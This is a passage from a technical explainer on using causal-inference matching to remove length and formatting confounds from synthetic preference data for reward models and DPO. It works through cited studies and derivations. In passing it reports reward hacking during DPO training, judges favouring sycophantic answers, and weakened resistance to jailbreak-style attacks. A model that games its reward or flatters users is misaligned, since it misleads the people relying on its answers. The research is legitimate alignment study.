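# Matching methods for removing confounds from synthetic preference datasets

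## Preference pairs, reward models and how synthetic data acquires confounds

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers of large language models use such datasets late in training to make a model's answers more correct, more honest or less harmful. Human raters can supply the labels, but they are slow and expensive, so much of the data is now synthetic, meaning that language models write the responses and a model or a simple rule decides which is better.

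The two responses in a synthetic preference pair rarely differ only in the quality the model is meant to learn. The chosen response is often also longer or has more bullet points, and a model trained on many thousands of such pairs can learn those features along with the quality or instead of it. Matching is a family of causal inference methods that statisticians developed for a similar problem in medical and social research. Applied to preference data, it would mean training on pairs whose responses are alike in everything measurable except the quality of interest. How well this works is mostly an open question, because few people who build preference datasets have used matching under that name.

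### Basic terms

The usual way to learn from preference pairs is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. A language model then trains against it, adjusting its writing to raise the score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the standard link between scores and labels, known as the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the probability that y_c wins is

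σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same sigmoid, with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the score. This score measures how much more probable a response y to a prompt x is under the model being trained, π, than under a fixed reference model, π_ref, on a log scale and multiplied by a constant β.

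Both methods use only the difference between the two responses' scores, so a property that the responses share cancels out, or nearly so. Any property that is more common in the chosen responses can help explain the labels, and the formula does not distinguish the property the dataset's maker intended from the others.

*An Introductory Tutorial on Propensity Score Matching in RStudio* defines a confounder in medicine as a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome but not on the causal path between them. For example, if doctors give a new drug mainly to younger patients, who recover more often anyway, the drug will look better than it is. In a preference dataset, a confound is a surface feature of the responses, such as token count, number of list items or subject matter, that predicts the label but is not part of the target quality (what the pair should teach).

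Randomized trials avoid confounding by assigning treatment at random, which makes the two groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured. Matching tries to recover this likeness without randomization, but only for measured variables. It does so by choosing treated and untreated patients with similar covariates (background characteristics such as age), as Stuart (2010) explains in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*. In the cancer study *Impact of Adjuvant Chemotherapy on Variant Histology of Upper Tract Urothelial Carcinoma*, for example, researchers paired patients who had received additional chemotherapy with patients whom doctors had only monitored. Each pair had to be of the same sex, within five years of age, and nearly equal in their estimated probability of getting the treatment. In a preference dataset, the chosen responses correspond to the treated patients, the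 rejected responses to the untreated patients, and the surface features to the covariates.

### How confounds get into synthetic pairs

The cheapest way to label a pair is to arrange in advance which response should be better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this with model size in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. For every prompt, a larger model wrote the chosen response and a smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one, with no judge to compare them. They hypothesized that the quality gap between the two responses (the "delta") can improve a model even when neither response is as good as what that model already writes.

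Geng and colleagues compared their preference data with the data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose makers had GPT-4o score responses from many strong models. They instead built about 265,000 pairs, each with an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as the preferred response and one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected response. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original Tülu 3 data raised it to 63.0.

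Size is a decent labelling rule, and GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs. The rule's agreement with gold answers is more mixed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports agreement of 84.5% to 89.1% on agentic tasks, where a model works through several actions, but only 66.3% to 66.8% on reasoning tasks. Those figures cover only the roughly one-fifth of pairs in which comparison with the gold answer could separate the responses. Random labelling errors tend to average out with enough pairs, but a confound biases the labels in the same direction across pairs, so more data reinforces it.

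The size rule can introduce confounds because it ties the label to the generator, and so to every difference between the two generators. Geng and colleagues read some of their own pairs. In some, the 3B model had the right answer and the 1.5B model did not, as one would hope. In others, the larger model had given more detail, or had written out its reasoning where the smaller one gave only an answer. Extra detail and written-out reasoning both make a response longer, whether or not it is right.

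The unintended differences between paired responses can also be substantive. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to manipulate into giving unsafe answers than the 1.5B model, and training a model to prefer the 3B responses lowered its average score for resisting such attacks from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues conjecture that the model learned this weakness from the pairs. That can explain only part of the drop, since training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1.

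A toy experiment in the same paper measures how readily DPO picks up a purely stylistic difference. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After training on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the labels were reversed and 6.1 when both responses had three headings.

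That last figure is relevant to matching because a pair with three headings on each side is exactly matched on heading count. Training on such pairs barely changed the habit. The experiment included them as a control, not as a proposed remedy. It is also an easy case, since the pairs were deliberately made to differ in heading count. In ordinary pairs, a style feature competes with many other differences, so its effect will be weaker.

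It is hard to tell what a model learns from ordinary preference pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of maths answers from a single smaller model, using all four combinations of right and wrong for the chosen and rejected answers. Every combination raised the model's maths accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. That may well be true, but the test does not establish it. It gives no reason to think that the chosen wrong answers were better reasoned than the rejected right ones, and some of the gain could come from any DPO training on reasoning text.

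Their scaling result is easier to interpret. They used one 3B model for all the rejected responses and stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. A model judge rated step coherence (whether each step of the reasoning follows from the last) on a five-point scale. As the gap in coherence between chosen and rejected responses grew from 0.96 to about 2 points, results on science and code improved. This is a good reason to pair generators that are far apart in ability, but they may also be far apart in style, especially when they come from different families, as the strongest pairings in this experiment did.

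Contrasting prompts also fix the label in advance, with only one generator. In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) prompted the same base model twice for each conversation. The positive prompt describes the assistant's reply as, for instance, harmless, and the negative prompt describes it as harmful. The response to the positive prompt is always labelled as chosen, and neither response is scored afterwards.

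RLCD was designed to produce cleaner labels than RLAIF, the standard alternative. In RLAIF, a model answers one prompt twice and a model then scores the two answers, which are often so alike that the score is close to random. A 7B model wrote the responses for both methods in the following comparison. On 2,000 pairs labelled by people for harmlessness, the preference model trained on RLCD's data matched the human labels 52.4% of the time, against 35.6% for the one trained on RLAIF's data. On helpfulness, the figures were 64.4% and 60.6%.

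To limit confounds, Yang and colleagues set two criteria for each pair of positive and negative prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely to bring out the desired attribute, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, so that the responses differ as little as possible on unrelated axes. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the paired prompts differ only in a short description in parentheses. Yang and colleagues suggest that keeping the wording similar often deserves more attention than making the contrast strong.

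RLCD's use of similar prompts resembles matching, but a reward model can exploit surface features of the responses, and similar prompts do not guarantee similar responses. In the RLCD paper's example, a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone. The chosen reply warns against it in 36 words, while the rejected reply encourages the user in 19. One pair cannot establish an average difference, but a refusal that gives reasons might tend to be longer than careless agreement. RLCD's pairs were later used as test data for length balancing.

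Another example in the paper is ambiguous in the same way. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the model trained with RLCD for helpfulness wrote five sentences, while the model trained with RLAIF wrote one. Yang and colleagues present the longer answer as more comprehensive, which it is, but the example cannot show how much of what the model learned was about content and how much was about length.

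In one variant, Yang and colleagues kept the contrasting prompts but had a model relabel the pairs afterwards, rather than using the labels fixed by the prompts. When a 7B model did the relabelling, GPT-4 preferred the fixed-label version in 75.8% to 88.8% of comparisons, depending on the task. With a 30B model the two versions were roughly even, and relabelling won 63.6% of comparisons on story outlines. A capable enough model can therefore take over the labelling, but its own preferences then enter the data.

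Language-model judges favour longer answers more strongly than people do, and they favour text that they generated themselves, according to earlier work reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also lists a preference for concreteness, meaning numbers and complex terminology. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for formatting bias by pairing wrong answers that contain LaTeX equations and step headers with correct answers in plain text. If a judge with these preferences labels a dataset, length, numbers and headers will predict the label even when both responses come from the same generator and prompt.

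A side experiment by Geng and colleagues provides the cleanest evidence that a judge's preferences affect the trained model through the labels. They had GPT-4o relabel their pairs of Qwen responses, leaving the text unchanged. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than those from the model trained on the size rule. Since both runs used the same responses, the labels must account for the difference, and the obvious explanation is that GPT-4o prefers longer responses. However, the experiment covers only one judge and one dataset, and the next measurements show that the size rule also has a length bias in some model families.

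### What one fixed pair of generators does

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong a confound becomes when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Let p_c and p_r be the rates at which the chosen and rejected responses, respectively, show a binary feature, such as containing a bullet list. Suppose a classifier sees only whether each response in a pair has a bullet list. It picks the response with the list, and guesses at random when both have one or neither does. Its accuracy measures the strength of the confound.

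It is right whenever the chosen response has a list and the rejected one lacks it, which happens with probability p_c(1 − p_r) if the two responses are independent. It is right half the time on ties, which have probability p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r). So

accuracy = p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r).

If lists are more common in rejected responses, the classifier can pick the response without one, so its accuracy in either case is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|.

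Suppose the larger model uses bullet lists in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the chosen response has a list, and in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, only the rejected one does. The remaining 38% are ties. A rule that picks the response with the list and flips a coin on ties is therefore right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs, which matches the formula. Among pairs where only one response has a list, that response is the chosen one 90% of the time. These figures don't depend on the quality of the answers, and a larger dataset wouldn't weaken the correlation.

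The result holds even if the two responses in a pair are not independent, although the proof assumes they are. The classifier's accuracy is always ½ plus half the difference between the share of pairs where only the chosen response has the feature and the share where only the rejected one does. That difference equals p_c − p_r however the responses depend on each other. The formula therefore applies to any preference dataset, regardless of who wrote or labelled the responses, with p_c and p_r as the feature's rates among chosen and rejected responses.

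As a first idea, balance could mean that a feature is equally common on both sides, which brings a classifier using only that feature down to chance. A corollary from Curci and colleagues shows why this is not enough. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems and half are casual questions. On maths problems, 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected responses use lists. On casual questions, these rates are reversed. Over the whole dataset, both sides use lists 55% of the time, so a classifier that looks only at lists is at chance.

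But a reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to favour lists in maths and disfavour them in conversation. It would then predict the label 75% of the time in each domain and overall, even though the dataset would pass a balance check on totals. Curci and colleagues point out that style features are often domain-specific (a box around the final answer means nothing outside maths), so a small overall gap can hide large gaps of opposite sign within domains.

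A second proposition covers pools of generators, where the two generators change from pair to pair. The accuracy then depends on the average gap over all the pairs, and gaps in opposite directions cancel. The average gap is zero if the labelling criterion responds only to the target quality and the feature is unrelated to that quality across the pool.

The first condition fails if the judge favors long answers. The second fails if stronger models tend to write longer answers, a possibility that Curci and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. The domain problem also recurs, because pooling helps only if the generators vary within each domain.

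### Single pairs against many generators

Curci and colleagues tested whether any of this hurts training. They started from a preference dataset built for OLMo 2, an open model family, with responses from many models and labels from a model judge. They then used fixed pairs of models to write new responses to the same prompts, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. Finally, they trained several models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on each version.

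Training on the first pair, Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B, made three of six models worse, while the original data improved all six. The original dataset was designed for OLMo2-1B-SFT and raised that model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training it on five different single pairs changed the score by an average of −0.14 points.

Length was an obvious suspect, and the two generators did often differ in it:

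| Data (chosen over rejected) | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original multi-model data | 55.25% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.66% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.49% | 524 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 86.96% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 47.72% | 0 |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | 43.84% | −8 |

A rule that always picks the longer response would be right on more than four in five of the Qwen and Gemma pairs. Replacing the 4B model with one eight times its size hardly changed this, so a wider gap in ability does not necessarily mean a wider gap in length. The OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length confound, but they also fell well short of the original data.

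The size of the length gap is a poor predictor of how much damage it does. Training on OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B gave the best results of the five single pairs for two of the trained models, but it made OLMo2-1B-SFT slightly worse. The Gemma pair has the largest length gap and did no worse than the others overall. This may be partly because the experiments used a version of DPO that divides each response's score by its length, which is known to weaken length bias.

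To test whether formatting alone could tell chosen from rejected responses, the researchers extracted 11 style features from answers to GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The features included bold text, bullet points, boxed answers and hash marks before the final answer, but not length. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, trained on these features alone reached an AUROC of 83% for one of the OLMo 2 pairs and 100% for another, more extreme pair of generators. This kind of surface-only classifier can also serve as a routine check on a dataset.

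AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly drawn chosen response higher than a randomly drawn rejected one, with ties counting half, so chance is again 50%. For a single binary feature, it equals ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|, as before.

A score of 100% means that practically no chosen response resembles any rejected response on these features, so there are no similar pairs for matching to select. Stuart describes the same problem in a medical setting. If every adolescent in a sample who uses drugs heavily also drinks heavily, no analysis of that sample can separate the effects of the two.

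Curci and colleagues argue that if the benchmark required the hash mark before the answer, the mark would appear on both sides of a pair and so would not predict the label. This holds only if both generators follow the format. If the larger model includes the mark and the smaller one omits it, the mark predicts the label because it reflects instruction-following, which the pair might legitimately teach. This could account for some of the 100% figure.

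The training curves support the same conclusion as the classifier, with a similar caveat. With single-pair data, DPO learned to rank the chosen response above the rejected one in about 27% more of the training pairs than in the other setting, but performance on benchmarks was worse. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model gets better at distinguishing chosen from rejected responses without getting better at the tasks. They argue that the quality gap was the same in both settings, so it could not explain the difference. But different models wrote the responses, and the study did not hold the quality gap fixed. A more consistent gap would also make the pairs easier to rank.

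Removing the style differences from the pairs and training again would settle the matter. Curci and colleagues did not run this experiment, which they considered impractical on a large mixed dataset because the relevant features vary by domain and nobody can list them all in advance. Matching faces the same difficulty because it can balance only the features that have been measured.

They tried more generators instead. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results, drew two models from different tiers for each prompt, and labelled the higher-tier model's response as chosen, again with no judge. The figures below are changes in the average over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

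| Trained model | Many models, with judge | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Three of the four models did better with nine generators than with two, but the results for those three stayed well below those from the judged data. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.11 points on IFEval but lost about three points each on GSM8K and a coding test.

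The modest improvement makes sense given how the pairs were made. The higher tier wrote the chosen response in every pair, so anyone who could recognise the generators would still know the label every time. The middle tier's style now appears in both chosen and rejected responses, which makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. Curci and colleagues also tried a smaller pool of seven models, each of which wrote only chosen or only rejected responses, and it helped less than the nine-model pool for three of the four trained models.

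### How strongly reward models pick up surface features

The results so far concern models trained with DPO, and the shortcut is mostly inferred from the data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the shortcut directly in reward models for five features: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

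For each feature, they made pairs of responses that differed in that feature and as little else as possible. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that traces of the rewriting would appear in both. These are within-pair matched responses under another name, built for testing rather than training. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote was used.

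Four reward models, all trained on an 80,000-pair collection called Skywork, scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five features, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human labels and +0.36 with labels from a reward model. Models used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people split about evenly.

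Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one of the two responses had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Both imbalances are mild compared with the 90% in the bullet-list example above, or with the Qwen and Gemma pairs, where the chosen response is longer in four out of five cases. If reward models can learn a marked preference for jargon from a 54.4% imbalance, the larger imbalances that fixed generator pairs can create in synthetic data should concern anyone who trains on them.

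For structure and jargon, a larger imbalance in the training data did not mean more disagreement between reward models and people. Structure has the larger imbalance, and the reward models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time. Yet they disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, because people liked the structured versions nearly as much. Jargon has the smaller imbalance, but the models disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs. An imbalance in the data can thus reflect something readers really want, and a serious bias can occur even where the imbalance is slight. Such a bias may originate elsewhere, for instance in uncounted features that tend to accompany jargon.

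## What has to be balanced in a preference dataset

Matching makes two groups alike so that the treatment can account for any remaining difference between them. A preference dataset has no obvious treatment, so anyone matching its pairs must first choose one. It could be the label, the target quality or a surface feature. Each choice requires balancing different variables, and the standard warnings about matching apply more to some choices than to others.

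### Label, quality or surface feature

Treating the label as the treatment means comparing the chosen responses with the rejected ones and requiring the two groups to have similar lengths, formats and so on. This version is the easiest to apply because every pair already has a label. It also suits data built by contrast, where researchers fix the label before generating the responses, much as trial organisers assign a drug before observing the outcomes. Geng and colleagues did this by marking the larger model's response as chosen, and Yang and colleagues by marking the response to the positive prompt as chosen.

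Taking the target quality as the treatment means pairing, for example, a correct answer with an incorrect one of the same length and format. This is arguably the comparison people want, but it requires a measure of quality that does not come from the label, such as a gold answer or a set of software tests. Honesty and helpfulness usually have no such measure. In contrast-built data, the label has to serve as an imperfect proxy for quality.

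If a surface feature is the treatment, quality stays fixed while the feature varies. Bharadwaj and colleagues use rewritten pairs of this kind, which are good for measuring a bias but awkward as training data. Neither response is better, so the label has to be based on something other than quality.

For Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the treatment is instead the whole text that a labeller sees (the prompt x and the two responses y and y′), and the label is the outcome. Each labeller has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every possible prompt and pair of responses, which is the preference they would express if they saw that combination. A dataset contains only a tiny fraction of these outcomes, and a reward model has to predict the rest. This account fits judge-labelled data well, because the judge reads responses that already exist.

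If the label is an outcome, sorting responses into chosen and rejected resembles a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who have a disease (cases) and look for similar people who do not (controls). According to *A simulation study on matched case-control designs*, matching in such studies mainly makes the estimate more precise and does little to remove confounding. The usual analysis of one-to-one matched case-control data has the same form as a Bradley-Terry model with a linear score. Both take the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the differences within a pair. Epidemiologists who match on age cannot estimate its effect, because age never differs within a pair, and the effect of length cannot be estimated from a length-matched preference dataset for the same reason.

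### Features written after the label

The usual advice is to match only on variables that the treatment cannot have influenced. *Statistical matching for conservation science* recommends matching only on variables that predate the intervention or do not change over time. *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* likewise warns against treating early postoperative events as baseline confounders. For example, if a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment will hide its benefit.

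In contrast-built data, the label is set before the responses are written, so every surface feature comes after it. The larger model's answers are longer because the larger model wrote them, and some of that length may be part of what the data is meant to teach. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a complete answer often needs elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. If completeness is part of the target quality, matching on length would discard part of the signal, because the chosen response in a pair of equal length will tend not to be much more complete than the rejected one.

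Matching on length can also distort the pairs that remain. Suppose that a response's length is the sum of its useful content and its padding. If two responses are equally long and the chosen one has 40 more words of content, the rejected one must have 40 more words of padding. Even if padding was unrelated to the label before matching, it predicts the label among the matched pairs whenever content does. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize padding. Many people would welcome that, but the penalty would result from how the pairs were selected, not from anyone's judgment. This is a calculation from a toy model, not an experimental result.

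Matching can also fail when a feature is hard to measure. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference-in-differences studies* warns that matching on past outcomes can reduce bias or create it, depending on the setting. It creates bias through regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Token counts have no measurement error, so this is not a concern for length, but a classifier's formality ratings do have error. If the larger model usually writes more formally and the two responses in a pair get equal ratings, there is a good chance that one of the ratings is wrong, and the chosen response will still be more formal on average.

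Matching on surface features can still be appropriate, because building a preference dataset has a different aim from medical research. A medical researcher usually wants to measure the whole effect of a drug, including the part that works through blood pressure. Someone who builds a preference dataset wants the reward model to learn correctness from the chosen responses and not their length, so they deliberately condition on a consequence of the label. They still have to decide which consequences are part of the target quality, and balance statistics can't determine that. Concision might be a confound in a dataset about factual accuracy but part of the target quality in a dataset about summaries. In judge-labelled pairs, the features exist before the label and so aren't consequences of it, although length may still be a by-product of quality.

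### What matched and opposed pairs do to the weights

There are two ways to balance a feature such as length. Within-pair matching uses pairs whose two responses are equally long. Across-pair balancing allows the lengths to differ but makes the chosen response longer in some pairs and shorter in others, so that the differences cancel over the dataset. The two methods affect training quite differently.

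A small model is enough to see this. Let the score of a response be w_q·q + w_ℓ·ℓ, where q is its quality, ℓ its length in some convenient unit, and w_q and w_ℓ are the weights that training adjusts. Write Δq and Δℓ for the chosen response's values minus the rejected one's. The chosen response's lead in score is then

m = w_q·Δq + w_ℓ·Δℓ,

and the loss on the pair, which training tries to reduce, is −log σ(m). Differentiating with respect to the length weight gives

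−(1 − σ(m))·Δℓ.

Training moves a weight opposite to its gradient, so a pair with a longer chosen response pushes the length weight up and a pair with a shorter one pushes it down. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability the model currently gives to the rejected response, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently have little influence.

If the two responses are equally long, Δℓ is zero, so the gradient for the length weight is also zero, regardless of the weights. A length weight that starts at 0.5 is still 0.5 after training on a million matched pairs. Matched pairs therefore neither add a preference for length nor remove an existing one. That preference may already be present, because reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, which may favour longer text. The heading experiment by Geng and colleagues is consistent with this, since pairs with equal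 heading counts barely changed the model's habit. In a real network, no single weight represents length, so updates for other features can still shift the preference, in a direction the linear model can't predict.

If two pairs have the same difference in quality, but one has Δℓ = +1 and the other has Δℓ = −1, their gradients with respect to the length weight cancel when that weight is zero. When the weight is positive, the model is more confident about the pair in which the longer response won, so that pair has less influence and the weight decreases. When the weight is negative, the reverse happens, so in both cases the weight moves towards zero.

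The size of their gradient depends on how well the model can already predict the label from quality. The table gives the average gradient when the length weight is 0.5.

| Lead due to quality (w_q·Δq) | Matched pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.098 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.122 |

Opposed pairs with an obvious winner are almost useless for correcting a length bias, because the model ranks them correctly with or without the bias. Pairs of equal quality work best. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient for these pairs, where each response is equally likely to be labeled "chosen". The gradient acts only on the surface features that differ, and vanishes once the model gives both responses the same score.

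The causal account leads to the same conclusion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suppose that a limited set of latent factors, such as correctness, tone and length, can summarize everything about a text that affects the label. To predict preferences for new texts, a reward model needs latent positivity, which means that every combination of factor values in the two responses must have some chance of occurring in the data. This is the overlap requirement of causal inference, applied to the factors instead of the literal texts. Exact matching on length gives every combination of unequal lengths a probability of zero. The data then contain no evidence about which of two unequally long responses a judge would prefer, and the reward model keeps whatever preference it started with.

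Weak overlap is already harmful in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-generated ratings, along with their scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed the labels from a fixed formula, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data. They trained reward models on only the texts and labels, then tested them on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

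| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data barely changes, so an ordinary held-out test set would not reveal the problem. In the full UltraFeedback dataset the correlation is 0.63, close to the value in the third row. Both factors are legitimate parts of the target quality, and the models still did poorly at distinguishing which one was responsible for the labels. There is no obvious reason quality and length should be easier to separate when they are correlated.

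### Why a zero average is not enough

At the start of training, both weights are zero, so the lead m is zero for every pair and the factor 1 − σ(m) is one half. The gradient on the length weight is then −½ times the average of Δℓ. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for DPO, multiplied by the constant β. The first step therefore creates a preference for length if the chosen responses are longer on average, but does not change the length weight if the average difference is zero. This is the basic argument for across-pair balancing.

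The argument fails once the model has learned something about quality, because the pairs no longer have equal influence. We can derive this from a hypothetical dataset. In half of the pairs, the chosen response is much better (Δq = 2) and longer (Δℓ = +1). In the other half, it is slightly better (Δq = 1) and shorter (Δℓ = −1). The average length difference is therefore zero. Suppose training has reached a quality weight of 1 and a length weight of 0, and we want it to stay there.

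| Δq | Δℓ | Lead m | 1 − σ(m) | Gradient on length weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 0.119 | −0.119 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.269 | +0.269 |

The average gradient is (−0.119 + 0.269)/2, or about +0.075, so training pushes the length weight below zero. Pairs in which the longer response wins contribute only a small gradient because that response already wins easily on quality. When the shorter response wins, its lead is narrower, and a penalty on length makes the label easier to predict. With the quality weight held at 1, the gradient reaches zero only when the length weight is −0.5, which gives both kinds of pair a lead of 1.5.

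A length-balanced dataset can thus produce a reward model that penalizes long answers, and some experiments with such data have found negative correlations between length and reward. The cause in this example is the link between the length difference and the quality difference, Δq. If Δq were 2 in both halves, the gradients would cancel and the length weight would stay at zero. So across-pair balancing needs equal numbers of longer and shorter winners, and the two groups should also have about the same distribution of quality gaps. This is difficult to check because usually nobody has measured the quality gap. A judge's scores could stand in for it, but they may reintroduce the judge's own length bias.

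Within-pair matching avoids this problem because Δℓ is zero in every pair and so cannot be correlated with anything. It adds no new bias, but it leaves an existing one in place. Opposed pairs can correct an existing bias but may overshoot if the quality gaps differ. Under the linear model, opposed pairs with equal quality gaps would correct the existing bias without adding a new one.

### Mean bias and leakage

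Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They divide the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its true quality, and spurious ones, which do not. Weight on spurious features can come from two sources. Mean spurious bias is a non-zero average difference in a spurious feature between chosen and rejected responses. Correlation leakage arises when differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in quality, as in the example above, and can occur even when the average difference in the spurious feature is zero.

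With one quality feature and one surface feature, their formula for the length weight at the end of training reduces to

w_ℓ = (2/β) · [E(Δq²)·E(Δℓ) − E(Δq·Δℓ)·E(Δq)] / D,

where E denotes an average over the dataset and D = E(Δq²)·E(Δℓ²) − E(Δq·Δℓ)². The first product in the brackets is the mean bias and the second is the leakage. In the worked example E(Δq²) is 2.5, E(Δℓ) is 0, E(Δq·Δℓ) is 0.5, E(Δq) is 1.5 and D is 2.25. With β = 1, this gives a length weight of about −0.67. The matching formula for quality gives 1.33, so the length weight is again minus one half of the quality weight.

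The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The score is a weighted sum of fixed features.
- The people or models who label the pairs respond only to the causal features.
- Score differences, scaled by β, stay well below 1 throughout training, so that a straight line can replace the sigmoid.
- D is not zero. Exact matching violates this condition, since it makes Δℓ zero everywhere, and the formula then leaves the length weight undetermined.

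The worked example has leads of 1 and 2, which breaks the third assumption. The agreement on the ratio is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that the formula is accurate in general.

Under these assumptions, Moya and colleagues conclude that either source "generically" produces a non-zero spurious weight, even with unlimited data. "Generically" excludes cases in which the mean bias and the leakage cancel exactly. Such cases are vanishingly rare mathematically, but one is important. Suppose a judge considers only quality and makes random errors of precisely the kind the Bradley-Terry model describes, with more errors on close calls than on clear ones. Logistic regression is known to recover the judge's true weights from enough data of this kind, including a weight of zero on length, even if better answers tend to be longer.

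In the worked example, balancing can create a length bias in data that had none. Suppose a judge with a quality weight of 1 and a length weight of 0 labels the same pairs of responses with Bradley-Terry errors. The better response now wins 88% of the time when the quality gap is 2 and 73% of the time when it is 1. The chosen responses are 0.15 units longer on average, but the gradient on length is zero at the judge's own weights. Someone who saw this imbalance might suspect a confound and randomly drop pairs with a longer chosen response until the average length difference reached zero. The gradient on length would then be about +0.046, and the reward model would learn a negative weight on length.

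The argument holds only if the reward model can detect quality directly and labeling errors follow the sigmoid, conditions that real datasets will rarely meet. Labels in contrast-built data don't follow the sigmoid even approximately, because the larger model's response is labeled as preferred regardless of how the two responses compare. Still, the example is a reason not to treat every length imbalance as a confound, particularly in data labeled by a careful judge.

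A simulation by Moya and colleagues comes close to this exceptional case. The simulated annotator used only the causal features. The spurious weights first overshot their predicted value and then gradually fell, but were still above it after 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to score differences growing too large for their approximation to hold. A training run of ordinary length may therefore end before the spurious weight shrinks, even where it should eventually do so.

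In another experiment, a language model learned to recommend one of two hotels from pairs in which price, distance and rating determined the better choice, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees were correlated with it. Accuracy was 92% on similar pairs, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. The model clearly learned to rely on the irrelevant details. The experiment cannot show how much of this reliance came from mean bias and how much from leakage, because a detail that correlates with quality will also be more common among the chosen hotels.

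Mean bias is the easier of the two to remove, and *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) does so without discarding data. It uses pairs in which the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one is the trained model's own attempt. In one of its datasets, about two thirds of those attempts were factually right, so the responses in those pairs differ in style but not in fact. One such pair has a 76-word reference answer and a 116-word attempt that reaches the same conclusion.

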